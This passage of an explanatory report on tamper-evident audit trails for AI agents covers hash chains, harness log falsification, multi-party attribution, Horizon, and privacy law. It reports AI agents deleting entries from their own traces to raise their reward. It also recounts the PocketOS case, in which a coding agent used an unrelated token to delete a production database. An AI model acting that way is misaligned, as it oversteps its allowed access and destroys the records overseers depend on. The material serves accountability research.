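With synthetic logs of 10,000 events, the system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes to record an event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Most of the extra space came from the more detailed event format, which took 476 bytes before adding a hash chain. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to sign a blockchain transaction, which a deployed system could do in the background.

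Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30. Bindschaedler and colleagues based this estimate on the computation they measured on a test network and the assumed fees of a cheap secondary network built on Ethereum. On Ethereum itself, the same 1,000 anchors would cost $6,885. Smaller batches cost more but leave events unprotected for less time. Batches of 10 would cost $22.95 and, at one event a second, leave a gap of 10 seconds, while batches of 1,000 would cost $0.23 and leave a gap of about 17 minutes.

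In a detection test, events were edited or deleted at ten positions in a 10,000-event log, including the last two events. The chain alone caught 9 of 10 edits and 9 of 10 deletions, missing only those at the final event. With Merkle batches, the system caught all of them, because it could compare each event with the hash stored when the batch closed. Only anchoring exposed a fork, in which an operator keeps two histories that begin the same way and shows them to different people. There were no false alarms.

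These rates follow largely from the design of the test. The figure is 90% because the researchers placed one of ten attacks at the very end, so it does not mean that chains miss a tenth of all tampering. The researchers also generated the events themselves. They timed the recorder on real coding-agent runs, but these contained only 38 events. They acknowledge that detecting a shortened log after an intrusion requires copies on another machine.

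The detailed format may help investigators more than the extra hashes do. In one planted incident, a text search of the plain log for the relevant policy check returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured field returned only the correct entry. The researchers chose both the incident and the queries, so the difference may be smaller in real incidents.

### Why the reported delays differ

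Nian and colleagues report a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a system that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. This is about 170 times the Flight Recorder's 48 microseconds, which cover only recording. The Aegis figure includes extracting the text of the call, sending it to another service, scanning it for signs of risk and applying the company's policies.

Other measurements support this explanation. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that recording an event in a hash chain takes 22 microseconds. In *Proof of Execution* (2026), a system that makes policy decisions as well as keeping records adds about 2.7 milliseconds. The policy decision takes 1.1 milliseconds of that, and sealing the record takes 0.8.

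Storing a record safely can take much longer than hashing it. In Shaw's tests, adding one decision to the database took a median of 15.6 milliseconds, mostly because of repeated exchanges between the service and the database. One customer's chain could handle about 58 decisions a second with acceptable delays. That is more than enough for a single refund agent but might not be enough for a large company with thousands of them. These delays are small compared with a model call, which usually takes a second or more.

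### What a valid chain does not prove

A valid chain that matches a recent outside hash shows that nobody has changed the recorded events since that hash was taken. It does not show that the records were accurate when the software wrote them, or that the software recorded every event.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a harness, the software that runs an agent and usually writes its log. They added a hash chain to the harness's log and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

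Records can also be missing entries when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues reviewed 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

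Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. In another test, one item was altered in each of 115 records. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. A majority of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that no amount of signing can close this gap. In the earlier case of three logged emails and a fourth that only the mail gateway recorded, suppose the company claims that every email had approval. Without the gateway's record, the log, its signatures and its checkpoints look the same whether or not an unapproved fourth email exists, so an auditor must reach the same verdict either way. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the fourth email exists, and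 "contradicted" would be wrong if the three logged emails were the only ones and all had approval. Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one authenticated email and a complete list of approvals that does not include it.

### Finding events that nobody recorded

Numbering can reveal some missing events. If the payments system numbers every request it receives and the log contains requests 1, 2 and 4, an investigator knows to look for request 3. A component that handles the action has to assign the number, because if the logging software assigns numbers as it writes, an event it never writes leaves no gap. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate numbering for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegations, and notes that an action outside these channels would remain invisible.

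Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested how well gaps in the numbering of log entries reveal the true count of actions. In simulations where entries disappeared one at a time, a 95% interval based on the gaps contained the true count 94.4% of the time. The interval never contained the true count when entries disappeared in blocks of 12, and contained it only 0.2% of the time when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers.

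If there is no reliable counter, two incomplete records can provide an estimate. Suppose a log lists 80 actions, a comparison of the company's files before and after the run reveals 60, and 48 appear in both. The log therefore caught 48 / 60 = 80% of the actions visible in the files. If it caught the same share of all actions, the total is

N ≈ (80 × 60) / 48 = 100.

The two records together contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different actions, so about eight are in neither.

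In a live test, Theodoro repeatedly shut down parts of the logging system while it recorded replayed agent sessions. An interval based on this method contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, compared with 10 of 277 without the record of what had changed. Another 23 runs had integrity problems, and counting them as failures would leave the method's 90% target unproven. The method also fails without warning if its main assumption is wrong. In simulations where the logs lost 20% more of the actions that left no visible change, the interval contained the true number only about a fifth of the time. The method can show a company that its logs are incomplete, but it cannot identify the missing actions.

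Start and end markers help detect records lost from the end of a log. In Sharif's proposed logging format, every session opens with a start record and should close with an end record that gives the number of records and a hash covering all the links between them. A session without an end record has crashed or lost its last entries. Someone who deliberately shortens the log could write a new end record, so detecting this also requires an outside copy.

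The format also requires high-risk systems to write one record before any action that changes something outside them and another with the result. If a payment request has no recorded result, an investigator knows to ask the bank. Shaw's service is stricter and gives no decision until it has saved the record. With the database set to save entries before confirming them, the service lost no records of decisions it had sent out in 70 runs covering 155,946 requests, nearly all with faults such as crashes and full disks.

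That rule has drawbacks. If the database fails, the agent must either stop or act without a decision and leave a marker that it did. The record can also include decisions that never took effect. In 287 cases, the service saved a decision but the requester never received it, so an entry marked "allowed" does not prove that the payment took place.

### A second record that the agent does not control

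The most direct way to find omissions and fabrications is to compare the agent's log with one that other software wrote. Dai and colleagues recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, as well as every program started and file changed, and compared this outside record with the harness's log. An item found only in the outside record is an omission, and one found only in the harness's log is a fabrication or an alteration. The comparison exposed all 28 false records that had passed the hash-chain check. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

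A record of model traffic alone can still be misleading. In 11 runs, the researchers changed a software test's result from failed to passed before it reached the model or the log. The false result appeared in both records, but the operating system had separately recorded that the test program failed.

An ordinary company may already have much of this second record, because its payments system, mail gateway and customer database usually keep their own logs. Staff can compare these with the agent's log. The main difficulty is identifying who acted, because when the agent shares an account with people, a payment from that account could have come from either.

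The agent must not be able to change the second record. Theodoro cites research in which agents deleted entries from their own traces when doing so raised their reward, sometimes without being asked. Dai and colleagues gave the recording software separate database accounts and blocked every network route except the one through the recorder. A company could let the agent's software submit entries but not edit or delete them. An operator who controls both records could still falsify both, so Dai and colleagues also obtained the model provider's copies of 708 calls, all of which matched exactly.

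### Shortening a record without breaking the chain

A company can delete payloads and still have a valid chain if the chain covers only their hashes. In the refund example, it could delete the text of the customer's file from event 1 but keep the time, the source and the hash, and the five links would still verify. As in Oswal's ledger, the hash can confirm that a copy matches the deleted text but cannot restore it.

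Deleting content from a record requires planning, because many formats hash the whole record. Removing any part of it then changes the hash and breaks the link to the next record. Sharif's format replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone", which states the reason for the deletion and keeps the original hash so that the next link still matches.

However, a tombstone can hide changes to earlier events. The original hash also covered event 3's link to event 2, and nobody can recompute that hash once the original event is gone. Someone could therefore replace event 3 with a tombstone, rewrite events 1 and 2, and still have a chain that appears valid. An outside copy of the session's closing hash would reveal the change, because that hash covers every link.

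Before deleting old records, a company can sign a checkpoint. For example, before removing events 1 to 3, it verifies them and signs a statement that the chain had three events and ended with h₃. An investigator can then check events 4 and 5 starting from h₃, and can use the checkpoint to test whether a surviving copy of the first three events is genuine. The checkpoint doesn't preserve what the events contained. An outside party should hold a copy of it, because a company that controls the signing key and the log could replace both the log and the checkpoint.

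A checkpoint that contains a Merkle root allows more selective deletion. Suppose a company has a million old events but needs only the 200 from the session that produced a memory note the agent still uses. The company can keep those 200 with their inclusion proofs, which take at most 200 × 640 bytes = 128 KB, and delete the rest. It must build and save the proofs before deleting the other events, because it needs their hashes to build them.

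An auditor may also want to know that the company deleted only what its rules allowed. Crosby and Wallach's tree stores a summary at each node, such as whether any event below it must be kept, and the hashes cover these summaries. When the server deletes a branch, it keeps the top hash and summary, so an auditor can confirm that the branch was marked as safe to delete. Each event must still be labeled correctly when it enters the log, which is difficult for an event like saving the false note.

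### Choosing who holds the outside copy

Every method of protecting a checkpoint or the end of a log relies on someone whom a potential tamperer cannot control. The methods differ mainly in whom people must trust.

| Option | How it protects the record | Whom one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | It refuses to change or delete files before a set date | Whoever runs the storage |
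| Transparency log | It adds the hash to a public Merkle tree that others can monitor | The log's operator, and the people who check it |
| Timestamping service | It signs a statement that the hash existed at a certain time | The service's clock and signing key |
| Public blockchain | Many computers keep a shared copy of the hash | The network as a whole |

Write-once storage is the only one of these methods that preserves the records themselves. With the others, a company that loses its files can prove that a log existed but not what was in it. A timestamping service does little to prevent forks, because a company could have two histories stamped and later present whichever suits it. Transparency logs and blockchains make that harder, provided everyone knows which entries belong to the company.

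Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If two companies have agreed on an auditor, they suggest that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They recommend a blockchain for parties that have not agreed on anyone to trust. Their advice seems reasonable, although they compared the options only in theory and tested only their own.

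A customer who worries about a supplier's agent could also hold the outside copy. The supplier would send the customer its event count and latest hash once a day, about 40 bytes in total. To rewrite anything older than a day, the supplier would have to produce a log that still matched the hashes the customer already had.

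## How links are lost when records pass between organisations

A customer who holds the latest hash of a supplier's log can tell whether the supplier has since rewritten the log, but cannot read it. The log may also cover only part of an agent's action. If the supplier's agent used another company's tool, and that tool sent instructions to a payment processor, three organisations each hold part of the record. An investigator has to obtain all three parts, show that nobody altered them on the way, and match the events in each with those in the next.

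### What chain of custody requires

Courts faced this problem with physical evidence long before computers. A chain of custody documents who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. If the payment processor sends an investigator an extract from its refund log, a chain of custody for that extract would record the same details.

| Part | What the documents must establish | For the extract |
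|---|---|---|
| Identity | The item in court is the item someone collected | The account and dates it covers, and the query that produced it |
| Transfers | Who passed it to whom, when and why | The employee who exported it and the person who received it |
| Integrity | Nobody changed it, or exactly what they changed | A hash taken at export and checked at each handover |
| Access | Who could read or alter it in between | The access log of the system that stored it |

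In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court repeated the general rule that a gap in this history normally affects how much weight evidence carries, not whether a court admits it. The other side can argue that the extract may be incomplete or altered, and the judge or jury decides how far to believe it.

A hash taken at export narrows that argument. A later hash or signature leaves the earlier period open, as Nian and colleagues point out.

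Since 2000, English criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A defendant who disputes a computer's figures therefore needs records that show the fault, but the prosecutor or its supplier may be the only one that has them.

### The Horizon prosecutions

Fujitsu built and ran Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, generally had to make up any shortfall between the cash they held and the amount Horizon calculated. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) reports that the Post Office prosecuted an estimated 736 people between 2000 and 2014.

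The Post Office's Horizon system copied transactions at each branch counter into an audit store held by Fujitsu. The Post Office could request extracts, but it often ruled on disputed shortfalls without consulting them. Subpostmasters had no such access, and on their own terminals they could look back only 42 days, later extended to 60, which was of little use if a discrepancy had begun earlier.

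In 2019 a group of subpostmasters won a civil case about the Post Office's Horizon system. The judge found numerous bugs, errors or defects that could and did cause shortfalls in branch accounts, according to a summary by the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2021). The High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6)* (2019) also dealt with remote access, which the Post Office had long denied was possible. In the original version of Horizon, Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing, and some of these could look as if the subpostmaster had entered them. Until July 2015, the later version's log of staff with the most powerful user accounts recorded when they logged on and off but not what they did in between.

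An extract from an accurate record can still mislead. In October 2012, a customer's bill payment of £76.09 at the Lepton branch in Yorkshire was reversed, and the subpostmaster denied reversing it. Horizon had made the reversal itself while recovering from a lost connection. Fujitsu's detailed logs made this clear, but the standard extract showed the reversal without identifying whether the system or the subpostmaster had caused it. A Post Office analyst warned in 2013 that people could misinterpret such data in prosecutions.

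A request for an investigation did not always lead to one. An earlier judgment in the litigation, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), says that Mrs Stubbs, a subpostmaster, never saw the outcome of any investigation into her case, although her member of parliament had intervened and, by her account, had been promised a full investigation. The judge found that the supposed investigation appeared to consist of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

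These failures decided the criminal appeals. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered whether a fair trial had been impossible because the prosecutions depended on Horizon's reliability, and whether prosecuting the appellants at all was an affront to the public conscience. It accepted both arguments for 39 of the 42 appellants and quashed their convictions. In the other three cases, it decided that Horizon's reliability had not been essential to the prosecution. In Josephine Hamilton's case, nothing indicated that the Post Office had obtained Fujitsu's audit data before she was convicted, and nobody had proved, independently of Horizon's figures, that any money was missing. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute.

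Longer retention or a hash chain would have done little to help these defendants, because Fujitsu already had the records. The defendants did not know what to ask for, the organisation prosecuting them controlled the requests, and the company whose software was in doubt produced and explained the answers. Middle Temple's *Abuse at the Post Office* concludes that nobody should assume computerised records are accurate. The case also shows that accused people need access to the records. An employee whose company blames them for an agent's payment is in a similar position to a subpostmaster, and needs a way to obtain the original events, with a field showing whether a person, the agent or the software made each entry.

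### Datasets that lost their licences

Horizon's records stayed with one supplier, but anyone can copy public training data, and few people copy the terms that came with it. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced more than 1,800 text datasets used to train language models back to their creators and compared the licences they found with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets, and error rates exceeded 50%.

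Much of this information still existed. When the researchers traced each dataset back to its paper or original web page, the share without a licence fell to about 30%. The link was lost when people copied the datasets. Someone combines several datasets into a collection, uploads it under a new name, and either fills in the licence from memory, copies it from the accompanying code, or leaves it blank. The next person copies the collection with its new label. Copying doesn't change the text, so a hash of the file would match at every later step even though the licence was wrong or missing.

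The researchers released a tool, the Data Provenance Explorer, that lets developers filter datasets by licence and trace them to their sources. In 2024 an industry group, MLCommons, introduced Croissant, a machine-readable format for dataset descriptions with a field for the licence. Both make it easier to pass on a correct licence, but a format cannot detect when an uploader has entered the wrong one.

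A later audit by the same initiative, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. A developer who reads only a dataset's own licence would miss most of the restrictions on its sources. Investigators similarly risk missing earlier information if they read only the last organisation's record of an agent's action.

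### One refund across five parties

Suppose an employee asks the company's main agent to settle a complaint. The main agent passes the refund to a sub-agent, which calls a payments tool from an outside vendor, and the tool instructs a payment processor to send the money. The records on either side of each of these four handovers can be matched reliably only if both contain the same identifier.

| Handover | Identifier that must cross | If it is missing |
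|---|---|---|
| Employee to main agent | The employee's verified account and the request's number | Nobody can show who asked for the refund |
| Main agent to sub-agent | The number of the parent run and of this delegation | The sub-agent seems to have acted on its own |
| Sub-agent to payments tool | The sub-agent's identity and the tool call's number | The vendor sees only the company's shared account |
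| Payments tool to processor | A payment reference, which the processor returns with its own | The payment cannot be tied to one tool call |

The company and the processor each have to send the other their identifier for the payment. If the processor doesn't return its reference, the company's staff would have to search for the payment by amount and time, which could match the wrong one if two customers received $450 within the same minute.

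Software engineers already use a single number to link records across a whole chain of requests. Under W3C's Trace Context standard, each request carries a 16-byte trace identifier in its header. This works well for matching records, although the receiving company may replace the identifier with its own, and then somebody has to store both numbers together. The identifier proves little about authority, because any program that sees it can copy it into another request. To show that the employee authorised the refund, each handover would also need a signed statement of who delegated what to whom.

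Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, call every delegation between agents a potential accountability gap. They point to A2A, a protocol Google published in 2025 to let agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes a card listing its capabilities and how others should authenticate to it. In April 2026, Kurtz and Krawiecka judged that A2A delegations still lacked accountability structures that outsiders could verify cryptographically.

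Small losses add up over several handovers. If each one preserves its identifier 95% of the time, independently of the others, the full chain survives in

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of cases. Different retention periods cause further losses. A company that keeps its records for two years can no longer follow the chain through a vendor that deletes its own after 30 days, unless it copied the vendor's part in time.

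### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues define two measures for this. Let ρ(s) be the true chain of responsibility for an action s, listed from whoever carried it out back to whoever started it, and let ρ̂(s) be the longest unbroken part that an investigator can recover, starting from the same end. Over n relevant actions,

attribution completeness = (number of actions for which ρ̂(s) covers all of ρ(s)) / n,

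attribution chain depth = (sum of the lengths of ρ̂(s)) / n.

In the refund example, ρ(s) has five members: the processor, the payments tool, the sub-agent, the main agent and the employee. Suppose one log recovers 5, 5, 3 and 1 of them for four refunds. Its completeness is 2/4 = 50% and its depth is 14/4 = 3.5. A second log recovers every member except the employee for each refund, so it could not show who requested any of them. Its depth is higher, at 4, but its completeness is zero. Nian and colleagues therefore use only completeness to judge whether a system is auditable, and treat depth as a diagnostic.

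Because ρ̂(s) must be unbroken, one missing link excludes all the earlier ones. If the sub-agent's record is lost, the recovered chain stops at the payments tool with a length of two, even if the main agent's log and the employee's request are both intact. This seems the right way to count, because without the sub-agent's record an investigator would have to guess which of the company's requests led to this payment.

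The chain is also a simplification. If one agent supplied the amount and another supplied the account number, the responsible parties form a branching graph, and completeness means recovering the relevant part of that graph. Even a single chain is hard to recover in full. Aegis, the checking system from the same research group, records which component made a tool call but only part of the delegation behind it. The group lists two unsolved problems: recording the full chain without making every framework use the same event format, and reaching a joint verdict when several companies each hold only part of the trace.

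### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud provider Railway hosted the database. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the founder's account, written the next day. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side.

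According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production data in nine seconds.

| Party | What it held | What it could not show by itself |
|---|---|---|
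| PocketOS | The agent's instructions, the file with the token, the command and the agent's later explanation | Whether Railway could still recover the data |
| Cursor and Anthropic | Probably some or all of the agent's session, though neither account describes their records | What happened inside Railway |
| Railway | The authenticated request, and backups | Why the request was sent, or that an agent had sent it |
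| Stripe, calendar and email providers | Payments, appointments and booking confirmations | The full booking as PocketOS had stored it |

Railway's system treated the request like one from an engineer's command line or an automated script. The request contained a token, the type of operation and a volume identifier, but it did not identify the agent, the task or the person who had started the session. Railway could trace the deletion only to a token belonging to its customer. The rest of the attribution chain was on the customer's side.

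The link between the token and its purpose had also been lost. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account, and he writes that Railway did not warn him of this. He also claims that Railway's tokens could not be limited. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that this choice was not obvious when creating one. A record of who created the token, for what task and with which permissions would have helped both companies, and software could have checked the deletion request against it before acting.

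Crane treats the agent's written explanation as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. The explanation fits the other facts, and the rules can be checked against the project's files. But the agent wrote it after the deletion, in reply to a question, and Anthropic's tests found that a model's answers about its past conduct changed with the wording of the questions. The original session is therefore better evidence of what the agent assumed when it sent the command.

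A lost link also made the damage look permanent. The deletion cascaded through Railway's records and made the backups appear unavailable, and more than 30 hours later PocketOS still did not know whether recovery was possible. It restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day helping customers rebuild bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails. Stripe was still billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database. Railway later recovered all the data, and now delays deletions requested this way by 48 hours.

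The outside records let PocketOS's customers keep working, but they were not designed to replace the database. Matching them took manual work, and Crane expected the billing mismatch alone to take weeks to fix.

A service provider's audit log can lose the field that links one organisation's records to another's. OpenAI (2026) describes how a missing setting stopped part of its platform from publishing customers' audit events after a reorganisation in November 2025. Its monitoring missed the problem, and OpenAI learned of it from a customer report the following February. The gap affected 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of access keys. OpenAI could rebuild many of the events from other databases, but not the field that recorded who had acted and that person's address and device. For six types of event, it could rebuild only the latest change to each item. A customer investigating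 a suspicious key from that period would learn that the key existed but not who had created it. OpenAI suggests that customers check their own identity and change records, but this helps only customers who kept such records.

### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Sometimes the text an agent wrote is all that remains, because someone has pasted it into a report or an email and left its metadata behind. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a way to put the identity of each agent into the text itself. Their method, implicit execution tracing, dates from March 2026 and works as follows:

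1. Each agent receives a secret key, and a trusted auditor keeps a register of all the keys.
2. As an agent writes, its key slightly raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others. The pattern changes with the preceding words, so readers should not notice it.
3. The auditor later tests the text against every key. If xⱼ(a) measures how well the token at position j fits the key of agent a, the score for a stretch of w tokens starting at t is f(t, a) = (xₜ(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)) / w.
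4. Where the best-fitting agent changes, the auditor marks a boundary, then assigns each segment to the agent with the strongest signal.

In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models given only the text assigned at most about 32% correctly. A simpler statistical method, which compares passages with a profile of each agent and uses no embedded signal, reached 73–77%. The signal therefore added roughly 5 to 12 percentage points over the best method that could work on ordinary text. It did not measurably reduce the agents' accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

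Finding the agent responsible for a failure is much harder. To test this, the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts in the Who&When benchmark, used the signals to restore them, and asked a language model which agent had caused the failure. The model was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, depending on how it searched the transcript. It was right in 0% to 4.2% of cases without the names or signals, and in 35% to 54% with the original names and no signals. The near-zero result is a weak baseline, because a transcript without names gives the model no name to choose. Guessing at random among four agents would be right 25% of the time.

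The method also requires every agent to run on software that can adjust its token probabilities, which a company using a model through a provider's interface often cannot do. Someone must keep the register of keys for as long as the texts might matter. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could remove the signal or forge another agent's.

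Even a perfect result would restore only the link from a passage to the agent that wrote it. The order of passages in a document does not show which agents communicated. The text also lacks the tool's arguments, the data the agent read, the approval and the person who made the request, unless an agent wrote them down. A payment or a deleted database may leave no text to test. For the refund, the employee's identity therefore has to be passed on at all four handovers while the agent is working.

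## Privacy, deletion requests and legal holds

Passing the employee's identity across all four handovers makes the refund traceable, but it also puts that identity into the logs of several organisations. A full record also contains data about customers and about people who never dealt with the agent. A company may have to delete some of this data on request, and a court may then order it to preserve everything it still holds.

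### What a full record gives away

An agent that resends the whole conversation with every model call copies a customer's file into each later prompt. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu and colleagues searched the agents' stored data for passages from documents the agents had read. On average, a passage appeared 8.1 times in LangGraph's records and 0.5 times in those of OpenAI's Agents SDK, although both had read the files equally often. To delete one customer's data, staff have to find every copy, including any in which the file format writes José as Jos\u00e9.

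Credentials get into audit logs the same way. An agent that opens a settings file to fix a fault may copy an access key into the log, and anyone who steals the log can then use the key.

A record can still expose private information after all this content is removed. Suppose a manager asks an agent about an employee's absences, and the log shows only which files the agent opened, including one from the company's counselling service. A colleague who sees that link learns that the employee has probably used the service, and that the manager's question led the agent to the file. Yet Zhu and Pu's models could not find the origin of any failure from bare events and links like these.

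*On Provenance and Privacy* (Davidson, Khanna and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three kinds of secret in a provenance record. Its example is a medical program that uses a patient's DNA variants and ethnicity to predict which disorders they are prone to, then refines the list using lifestyle, family history and symptoms.

- Data privacy keeps the patient's list of disorders hidden.
- Module privacy stops users from working out how the first step turns inputs into disorders. Otherwise, anyone with a patient's DNA data could make the prediction themselves.
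- Structural privacy hides how the steps connect, such as whether the program used lifestyle data to produce the first list.

Statisticians often protect people's privacy by publishing only totals or adding random noise. Neither method suits provenance records, because someone tracing an error needs the exact values. The remaining option is to hide some fields completely, but choosing which ones is surprisingly hard.

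### Choosing which fields to hide

Davidson and colleagues call a step Γ-private if a user who sees only the visible fields cannot guess its output, for any input, with a probability above 1/Γ. They illustrate this with a step that has two inputs, a₁ and a₂, and three outputs:

| Input (a₁, a₂) | Output (a₃, a₄, a₅) | Still visible if a₂ and a₄ are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | a₁ = 0, a₃ = 0, a₅ = 1 |
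| 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | a₁ = 0, a₃ = 1, a₅ = 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | a₁ = 1, a₃ = 1, a₅ = 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | a₁ = 1, a₃ = 1, a₅ = 1 |

If the log hides a₂ and a₄ in every run, a user who wants the output for the input (0, 0) sees two rows with a₁ = 0. One has a₃ = 0 and a₅ = 1, and the other has a₃ = 1 and a₅ = 0, but the user can't tell which row has a₂ = 0. Since the hidden a₄ could be 0 or 1 in either row, there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible outputs, so Γ = 4. Hiding both inputs instead also hides two fields but protects the step less, with Γ = 3, because the four rows contain only three different outputs.

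Hiding a value achieves nothing if people can recompute it from what stays visible, as they can when a well-known tool reformats a phone number and only the result is hidden. For a whole workflow, Davidson and colleagues report that finding the set of fields to hide that protects privacy with the least loss of useful information is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Their guarantee also assumes that users are allowed to see all the links between steps, so it would not have protected the employee who used the counselling service. It also requires steps with fixed fields and a definite function, which a language model reading free text doesn't have.

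### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company may put in an agent's audit trail. Personal data must be relevant and limited to what the company needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and the company may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). Article 17 also gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. The company normally has one month to respond to a request.

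Article 17 of the GDPR resolves most of the conflict between a company's duty to keep audit data and its duty to erase personal data. The right to erasure does not apply to the extent that the company needs the data to meet a legal obligation under EU or national law, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The AI Act's retention periods for logs do not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

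The words "to the extent" matter, because they mean that a company has to apply the exceptions to particular pieces of data and cannot exempt a whole log. If a customer asks for erasure after a refund, the outcome might be:

| Data in the log | Likely outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, date and recipient of the payment | Keep for the statutory period | Accounting law requires it |
| The email claiming that a manager promised a refund | Keep while the refund is in dispute | The company needs it for a legal claim |
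| An illness the customer mentioned in passing | Delete | Neither purpose needs it |
| Forty later prompts that repeat the email | Delete most of them | A few copies are enough to show what the agent read |

The last row is debatable, since an investigator may need the exact prompt behind the payment. The company could keep that prompt and delete the rest.

Sometimes the person in a record wants it kept. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, people can ask a company to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim. An employee whose company blames them for a payment an agent made might well do this.

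Keeping audit records can still conflict with deletion requests. Possible future usefulness, the usual reason given for keeping full lineage indefinitely, is neither a legal obligation nor a legal claim. A company also has a problem if it can't delete one person's data from its log without destroying everyone else's. An order from a court outside Europe does not count as a legal obligation under EU or national law, though the exception for legal claims may still cover the data.

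### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI faced such an order in 2025. The New York Times had sued it for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted to use ChatGPT's logs to measure how often it reproduced their articles. Meanwhile, OpenAI was deleting chats at users' request, normally within 30 days.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that it still had tens of billions of conversations, and that users' privacy mattered more than speculation about the deleted ones. In an *Order* (Wang, 2025) three days later, the judge responded by describing a hypothetical user who gets around The New York Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks for the chats to be deleted. If many people did this,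 the surviving logs would no longer be representative.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a million chats reproduce an article, and that users delete half of those but only a tenth of the other 999,000. The share of surviving chats that reproduce an article is then 500 / 899,600 ≈ 0.056%, down from 0.1%, so even a random sample of them would understate the copying by almost half. The judge left open whether such a bias had occurred.

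According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero-retention terms, whose data OpenAI did not store. OpenAI moved covered users' deleted chats to a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. Its deletion policy had always exempted data it was legally required to keep, though few users probably expected the exemption to apply to them.

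The duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the news organisations had listed, wherever the users were.

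### From keeping chats to handing them over

In the next dispute, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million de-identified conversations. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats, so it did not draw on the data set aside under the preservation order. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that, by the plaintiffs' own admission, more than 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant to their claims about ChatGPT's outputs. On that figure, fewer than 2,000 of the conversations would be relevant.

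OpenAI offered to search for the relevant chats and hand over only those. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the court rejected this. Unrelated chats can also be evidence, because they are needed to calculate how common copying is. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The users' protections were the sample's small size relative to the whole, de-identification and a strict confidentiality order.

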